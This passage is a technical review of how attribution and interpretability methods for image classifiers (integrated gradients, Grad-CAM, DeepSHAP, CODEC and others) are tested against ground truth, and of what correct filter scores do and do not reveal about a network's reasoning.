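Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline, (0, 0, 0), but passed with the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), which looks nearly the same. With the black baseline, every background pixel differs from the baseline by 20 in each colour value and can receive a score. With the true background as the baseline, these pixels score zero whatever the network's weights, because they equal the baseline. All the other pixels count as relevant, so precision without regard to sign is then automatically 1. Passing this test is therefore weaker evidence for the method than it seems. The failure with black is still a useful warning that a slightly wrong baseline can make the method fail.

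Occlusion, which covers small windows of the image and measures the change in output, also failed when the windows were filled with black and passed when they were filled with the true background. LIME, which hides whole segments of an image and fits a simple model to the outputs, failed with one segmentation algorithm and passed with two others, although one of those two failed at a stricter threshold of 0.6.

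DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values with a backward rule based on DeepLIFT. It passed when Zhang and colleagues ignored signs but failed on positive pixels alone and on negative pixels alone. It located the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DeepSHAP is not effective at distinguishing supporting pixels from opposing ones. However, they ran it with the black baseline that made integrated gradients fail, so the sign errors could come from the baseline. A run with the true background as the baseline would help show whether the method or the baseline caused the errors.

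Zhang and colleagues gave three other methods an easier test. They judged Grad-CAM only on positive pixels, because it is designed to show only those, and blurred the ground truth to allow for its coarse maps. They did the same for IBA, which adds noise to activations to find which ones the prediction depends on, and ExPerturb, which searches for a region that preserves the output. All three passed, but because the test was easier, Grad-CAM's pass is not comparable with DeepSHAP's failure. Grad-CAM covered most of the relevant pixels but lost precision when its map was enlarged, and it came last in a separate ranking of eight methods by F1 on positive pixels.

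### The effect of unfamiliar inputs

Tests that replace pixels risk confusing the network with altered images. The extra channels in AttributionLab imitate this confusion. At each pixel, they compute

ReLU( 1 − Σᵢ Cᵢ(r, g, b) )

where the sum runs over detectors for the target colours and the background. The result is 0 for a familiar colour and 1 for any other. Through their random connections, these channels then disturb the counts. Replacing a pixel with black, a common choice, is enough to set them off.

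Zhang and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods with three pixel tests and compared each ranking with the one from their ground truth. Insertion adds the highest-scoring pixels first, and deletion removes them first. Sensitivity-N replaces random groups of pixels and correlates the change in output with the sum of the replaced pixels' scores. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each test's ranking and the ground-truth ranking. The recalculated values were calculated by applying the standard formula to the ranks printed in the paper.

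| | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs upset the network (reported) | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| They do not (reported) | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Unfamiliar inputs upset the network (recalculated) | −0.36 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| They do not (recalculated) | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

The reported correlations for all three tests are higher in the network where unfamiliar inputs cause no problems, and the gap is wider after recalculation. But the recalculation also reverses the order of the tests in that network, where insertion then has the highest correlation and Sensitivity-N the lowest. Correlations over eight methods are also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 0.38 for unrelated rankings.

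A more serious flaw in the comparison is that the true ranking comes from positive pixels in one condition and from all relevant pixels in the other. This difference alone moved IBA from second place to last or nearly last, because IBA cannot mark negative pixels. The appendix also contradicts the main text. It labels the second condition as free of the effect but then describes that network as still having the extra channels and still being susceptible. Black pixels certainly disturb the first network, because Zhang and colleagues built it that way, but it is uncertain how much this harms the pixel tests.

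### Trained networks with cut connections

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, obtained a partial ground truth from ordinary trained classifiers, including VGG19 and ResNet152. Their test, DiFull, arranges four photographs in a 2×2 grid. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head. The other three cannot influence its logits, so an explanation of those logits is wrong if it gives them any score. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, so the test can detect explanations that highlight typical features of a class even where the output does not depend on them.

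The test measures the share of positive scores that falls on the correct photograph. An explanation that spreads its scores evenly gets 0.25, and a perfect one gets 1. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were nearly perfect, as they had to be, because the gradient for a disconnected region is zero. Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM and the other heatmap methods that give each filter one coefficient highlighted both photographs of the repeated class.

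Despite this failure, Ablation-CAM's filter scores are correct up to a common factor. ResNet152 ends in a linear readout, so switching off a whole map changes the top-left logit by exactly the filter's contribution from the top-left photograph. The error arises when the method multiplies each score by the entire map, including activations that never reached the logit.

Grad-CAM has the same problem when its coefficients are used to calculate contributions. Suppose filter 2 of the toy layer, with its weight of 2, has an average activation of 0.5 in the top-left photograph, 8 in the bottom-right one and 0 in the others. Its contribution to the top-left logit is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid, and multiplying this average by the total activation gives 2 × (0.5 + 8)/4 = 4.25. Multiplying gradient and activation at each position before summing gives the correct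 value of 1.

Rao and colleagues call a good result on DiFull necessary but not sufficient, because the test cannot check scores within the correct photograph. They also warn about the version of LRP that did best in their wider comparison. This version passes back only positive relevance in the convolutional layers, and someone could rewrite a network, without changing its outputs, so that the method gives credit to pixels that have no influence.

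### Is a built network a fair test?

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one. The colour detectors show a large difference. On the straight path from the background to an orange pixel, the orange channel stays at 0 for the first 99.7 percent and rises to 1 in the last 0.3 percent. In the trained Inception network, by contrast, the output usually flattened early on the path from black. The orange channel also has a narrow peak at the pixel's actual value, where any small change in red lowers the activation and the gradient depends on a software convention.

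A method that fails in a simple, fully understood network is not necessarily unreliable in a complicated one, because a network that is easy for people to understand may still be hard for a method based on gradients. Each failure therefore needs an explanation before we can draw conclusions about trained networks. The baseline result generalizes to trained networks because it follows from the formula for integrated gradients. Grad-CAM's error on DiFull also generalizes, because the averaging causes it and the convolutional layers were trained in the usual way. The cause of DeepSHAP's sign errors has not been established, so it would be premature to expect them in other networks.

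One answer to the objection is to train a network on a known function. Eberle and colleagues wrote a model by hand that measures the similarity of two inputs, then trained a neural network to reproduce it exactly for every possible input. They reason that explanations of the two should be the same, which gives a ground truth for a network with learned weights. This ground truth covers the contributions of inputs but not those of filters, because two networks can compute the same function with entirely different filters.

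## What does good agreement show about a network's reasoning?

Suppose a method gives the toy filters scores of exactly (3, 1, −4, 2), matching their true contributions. The scores then describe how the layer's output produces the logit, but they don't necessarily show why the network called the image a wolf.

The claim about the logit is exactly true when the readout is linear, but when nonlinear layers follow the filters, its truth depends on the definition of contribution. Even in the linear case, the contributions describe only the last of the network's many layers and don't explain what produced the activations.

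### Averages over images

The claim that the scores match the contributions usually rests on an average, which can hide failures on the images that matter most. Suppose a network with a linear readout sees 1,000 photographs of wolves and misclassifies 50 of them. If "dog" is the only other class and its logit is always 0, the wolf logit is negative for every error. Ablation-CAM divides the contributions by this logit, so every score has the wrong sign on the 50 misclassified photographs, which are the ones a developer would want to understand. The cosine similarity with the true contributions is −1 on those photographs and 1 on the other 950, which gives a high average of 0.90.

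Reporting agreement separately for correct and incorrect predictions would reveal this problem. Other small groups of images, such as wolves photographed without snow, may also need their own agreement scores.

### A correct score for a background cue

Filter 1 of the toy layer responds to snow and contributes 3, more than any other filter. A method that gives it a score of 3 is correct. From that score, a developer who knows that the filter detects snow learns that the network relies on the background. If the same wolf stood on grass, filter 1's activation might drop to 0. With the other activations unchanged, the logit would fall from 2 to −1 and the probability of "wolf" from 0.88 to 0.27.

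A second network could have the same activations and class weights for this image, but with a filter 1 that responds to grey fur. This network would recognize the animal, while the first mostly recognizes its surroundings. The contributions would again be (3, 1, −4, 2), so every metric that compares scores with contributions at this layer would give the same result for both networks.

Knowing what a filter detects is still not enough to predict how the network would respond to a different image. Suppose that an earlier layer lets snow suppress filter 2, which detects pointed ears:

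a₂ = ReLU(5.5 − 0.5 × a₁)

With a₁ = 10, this gives the activation of 0.5 from the toy example. If the snow disappears from the photograph, filter 1 loses its contribution of 3, but filter 2's activation rises to 5.5 and its contribution rises from 1 to 11, so the wolf logit rises from 2 to 9. The snow therefore lowers the logit by 7, even though the snow filter contributes +3 at the last layer. This shows that a score can be correct for a filter but wrong for the pattern that the filter detects.

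### Filters and patterns do not match one to one

A filter may respond to several patterns. Suppose filter 4 has a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 4, of which 2.5 comes from fur and 1.5 from rocks. Its contribution of 2 then consists of 1.25 from fur and 0.75 from rocks, but the score does not separate the two.

One pattern may also involve many filters, so a perfect ranking of filters can give the wrong ranking of patterns. In a larger layer, pointed ears might add 0.2 to the logit through each of 20 filters, for a total of 4. That is more than the snow filter's 3, but a list of the highest-scoring filters would put snow first and might leave out ears.

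Some evidence suggests that deep layers spread information widely. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) reports an experiment in which a new linear classifier received only a random tenth of the 1,024 final channels of ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, averaged 87.51 percent, compared with 88.23 percent for all the channels. Most of the useful information was therefore available in many different subsets. Because the classifier was new each time, the result does not show how the original network used that information.

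Describing filters in words is harder still. Yang, Kim and Joo (2022), in *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Visual-Semantic Filter Attention*, trained a second model to translate activations into words. When they gave it one filter's activations and suppressed the rest, the descriptions were very poor, and they suspected this was because many filters capture features jointly. Their final method uses all the feature maps, giving more weight to those that are active in the same places as the target filter's map.

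In a human evaluation of this method on a 50-layer residual network, the precision of the top description was 0.46 for the last stage and 0.26 for the stage before it. NetDissect, an older method that compares activations with labelled image regions, reached 0.24 and 0.20 for the same stages. At these rates, an explanation with perfect filter scores could still give many of the filters the wrong word. The new method also risks giving a filter a word that describes other filters, since it draws on those active in the same places.

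### Correct scores in a misleading heatmap

In a 50-layer residual network, a single position in a final 7×7 map can depend on almost the whole image. The heatmap colours the positions where a filter is active, but the part of the image that activated the filter may be elsewhere.

Suppose the snow filter responds most strongly where snow meets fur. With the correct weight, it produces a bright band around the wolf, and most viewers would conclude that the network relied on the animal. The filter's score and the position of its activation are both correct, but the heatmap doesn't show that the activation depends on the snow.

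### Tracing contributions back to the image

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) try to connect what activates a filter with how it affects the output. They argue that an explanation needs both a unit's sensitivity to the input and its effect on the output, which they call its receptive field and projective field, terms borrowed from neuroscience.

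Their method, CODEC, starts from a version of integrated gradients. The image changes in a straight line from a baseline to its actual pixels, and each hidden activation hⱼ follows along:

contributionⱼ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂hⱼ) × (dhⱼ/dt) dt

The usual method for a hidden layer instead moves the activations in a straight line, which can produce combinations that no image would cause. The two versions agree in a linear readout.

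The rate dhⱼ/dt is a sum over pixels, so the filter's contribution can also be divided among the pixels. For instance, filter 1's contribution of 3 might consist of 2.7 from pixels that show snow and 0.3 from pixels that show the wolf, which would reveal the background cue. Adding the shares over pixels gives the filter's contribution, and adding them over all filters in the layer gives each pixel's ordinary integrated gradient. For their published pictures, Melander and colleagues used an approximation that needs less computation, based on the gradient at the actual image, and showed only the positive shares.

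They calculated channel contributions in ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The output was the highest logit for each image, and the integral used 10 steps. The calculation took about 4.1 hours on one graphics processor for all 16 blocks. Contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and the concentration increased with depth.

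Melander and colleagues separated each channel's positive and negative contributions before summing them over the image. In early layers, channels with large positive totals also had large negative totals. This correlation weakened with depth. They suggest that early channels need both positive and negative contributions to remove correlations between nearby edges and textures.

Part of the trend probably arises because the readout is linear, so almost no cancellation can occur within a map if the baseline activations are near zero. Good agreement on net scores is therefore less informative about a filter's role in early layers than at the last layer.

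CODEC then finds groups of channels that tend to contribute together, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input from a small number of learned patterns. Melander and colleagues call these groups modes and build them from positive contributions only. The modes matched image classes more closely than individual channels did, which again suggests that the network spreads its evidence over many filters.

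To test the modes, they removed the channels with the largest weights in the mode that best matched a class. For the "black widow" spider, they used the two best-matching modes, and removing 2 percent of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class while leaving other classes largely unaffected. Across ImageNet classes, selecting channels by contributions required fewer removals than selecting them by activations. Removal measures an effect on the output, which favors a method based on contributions. The test could still have failed, because the modes summarize many images and might have missed channels that matter for a whole class.

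Melander and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping only the selected channels. The altered network still classified the target class accurately but not the others. This is weaker evidence, because a network left with only the channels that support "black widow" might give that answer for every image, which would make it right on every black widow and wrong on everything else. Counting how often it mistook other images for black widows would show whether this happened.

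### Amplifying and removing filters

In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) studied a much smaller network, with 224 filters in three layers, that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. They stored statistics about each filter in a structured record called a Manifestation Unit, to let people search the filters with ordinary questions. They tested whether the filters retrieved for a class influence that class.

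The records link filters to classes through activations, without using contribution scores. For each filter, p(c) is the mean activation on class c divided by the sum of the means for all ten classes. Selectivity is

1 − H(p) / log 10

where H is the entropy of p, a measure of how evenly the activation is spread. The result is 0 for a filter that responds equally to every class and 1 for a filter that responds to only one. The search returns only filters whose strongest association is with the requested class.

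In the amplification test, Chouman and colleagues tried to change the network's prediction for images of one class to another class by multiplying the activations of eight retrieved filters by 30, 50 or 70. A trial succeeded if the prediction switched to the target class and its probability rose by more than 0.1. The retrieved filters succeeded in 76.3 percent of 270 trials, compared with 6.7 percent for eight random filters. Filters chosen by selectivity alone, without the rule about the strongest association, succeeded in 58.9 percent.

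These changes are far outside the network's normal range. In the toy layer, multiplying filter 2's activation by 30 would raise its contribution from 1 to 30 and the logit from 2 to 31. Chouman and colleagues argue that the low rate for random filters rules out brute force as an explanation, but the random filters could have disrupted most predictions and still scored 6.7 percent. With nine possible target classes, a method that always changed the prediction to a random other class would hit the target only 11 percent of the time. The test does show that the retrieved filters push the prediction in a particular direction.

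Removing filters is a better test of how the network works on ordinary images. Chouman and colleagues took images that the network classified correctly and set the activations of eight retrieved filters to zero. Accuracy fell by 38.3 points, from 100 to 61.7 percent, compared with 3.6 points when they removed eight random filters. The gap between retrieved and random filters grew from 11.2 points with three filters to 25.3 with five and 34.7 with eight, so no single filter was responsible for the effect. For deer, the gap was only 4.7 points with eight filters.

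Neither test would distinguish a filter that detects ships from one that detects water. If most ships in the photographs are at sea, a water filter will be strongly associated with "ship". Amplifying it could turn other predictions into "ship", and removing it could make the network miss real ships. Both results would show that the filter influences the prediction, but not that it responds to ships. Chouman and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not trace causal paths or identify interactions that could confuse the results. They also acknowledge that a single top class is inadequate for a filter that responds to several patterns.

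### Does a filter's visual focus predict its effect?

Shu tested whether what a channel seems to show is related to what it does. The method turns a channel's activations back into an image by sending them backwards through the network's derivatives, with small corrections that rescale the signal on the way. These corrections are trained to make a weighted sum of the channels' images reproduce the original photograph.

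The resulting images show most of the scene in every deep channel, including the background. Shu then weighted the images by the class weights and measured how much of their energy, the sum of squared pixel values, fell on the object. In a test on bird photographs with ConvNeXt-Base, the share was 42.5 percent both for the channels with positive weights and for those with negative weights, but 72.2 percent for the signed sum of all channels. Shu attributes the difference to the background, which is common to both groups and cancels when they are added. If so, the focus on the bird comes from the combination of channels, and a list of separate filter scores would not show it.

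However, the images depend on how Shu trained the corrections. Adding a mild penalty for spread-out images made the channels look more focused and improved the reconstruction of the bird photographs. The training objective therefore partly determines how much background a channel appears to contain.

In a separate experiment, Shu ranked channels by how much of each one's energy fell on the tail of one Birman cat, then used the ranking to remove them one after another for every Birman image in the test set. With 70 percent of the channels removed, the probability of "Birman" was 0.61 when the channels most focused on the tail were removed first, 0.88 when the least focused were removed first, and 0.83 when the order was random.

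Visual focus therefore gave some information about a channel's effect, but it is less clear that the tail itself was important. Channels that focus on the tail may also focus on the rest of the cat, and the experiment tested only one region of one reference image for one class. Repeating it with the head and with a patch of background would show whether the region matters. Shu also did not compare the ranking with one based on contributions, so the experiment does not show whether visual focus adds anything to a good filter score.

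### Does the network still work in the same way?

A pixel explanation can pass a test based on the output even if it makes the network work differently. Zhang and Mcmillan showed this by searching directly for the pixels that give the best insertion score. They then repeated the search but blocked any adjustment that would have switched on a hidden unit that was inactive for the original image.

The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. Activation similarity is a cosine similarity that measures how well the explanation preserves the activations of the last feature layer. The last column comes from a check with entirely black images, where there is nothing to explain.

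| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Activation similarity | Black images that received an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.701 | not tested |
| Search with the constraint | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.757 | 0.1% |
| Search without the constraint | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.592 | 97.1% |

The unconstrained search had by far the best insertion score, but it also found "important" pixels in 92.8 to 97.9 percent of black images across four networks. Zhang and Mcmillan conclude that the search raised the class probability by activating different feature detectors from those the network had originally used. The insertion score alone did not reveal this problem. The deletion score was a sign of it, since the unconstrained search scored worst on deletion of all the methods they compared on ImageNet.

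Preserving activations is also different from scoring filters correctly. On VGG16, the activation similarity was 0.640 for Grad-CAM++, 0.631 for Score-CAM, 0.594 for LIFT-CAM and 0.537 for Grad-CAM. In Jung and Oh's comparison with Shapley values on the same type of network, LIFT-CAM matched the values far better than the other three, and Score-CAM was last. The activation test evaluates the pixels in the finished heatmap, while the Shapley comparison evaluates the filter scores used to make it.

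Zhang and Mcmillan call activation preservation a proxy for preserving the network's computation, but the proxy is imperfect. Showing the network the entire image preserves every activation but explains nothing. Hiding an irrelevant object can also greatly change the activation of a filter whose class weight is zero, without affecting the logit. Weighting each change by the filter's contribution would bring the measure closer to what the network used for the prediction.

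### Is a causal effect enough?

Melander and colleagues argue that studying what activations represent does not show how a network's parts causally affect its output. Their experiments on a vision transformer support this view. Removing units in the network's deeper half whose activations were most closely associated with a class did more damage to other classes than to that class. A unit can evidently carry information about a class while counting against it, so anyone relying only on the association would wrongly conclude that the unit supports the class.

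Causal claims are also easier to check than claims about meaning. We can measure whether setting filter 1 to zero lowers the logit by 3, but people can disagree about whether the filter detects snow or brightness.

Others argue that an explanation must also cover the content of features and how they interact. Zhang and Mcmillan object that tests based on the output show whether features influence a prediction but not how. Melander and colleagues partly agree, since they consider a unit's sensitivity to the input just as necessary as its effect on the output. The two wolf networks illustrate the objection, because their filters have identical effects on the logit but only one network would recognize a wolf on grass.

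The second view is more convincing when the claim is about reasoning, because people normally use an account of someone's reasoning to predict what they would do in a different case. Filter scores alone do not support such predictions. Adding the names of the patterns may not be enough either, as the example of snow suppressing the ear filter shows. A direct test would replace the snow in a photograph with grass, use the explanation to predict the change in the logit, and compare the prediction with the actual change. In their experiments, Melander, Chouman and Shu intervened on channels inside the network and did not change the objects in the picture.
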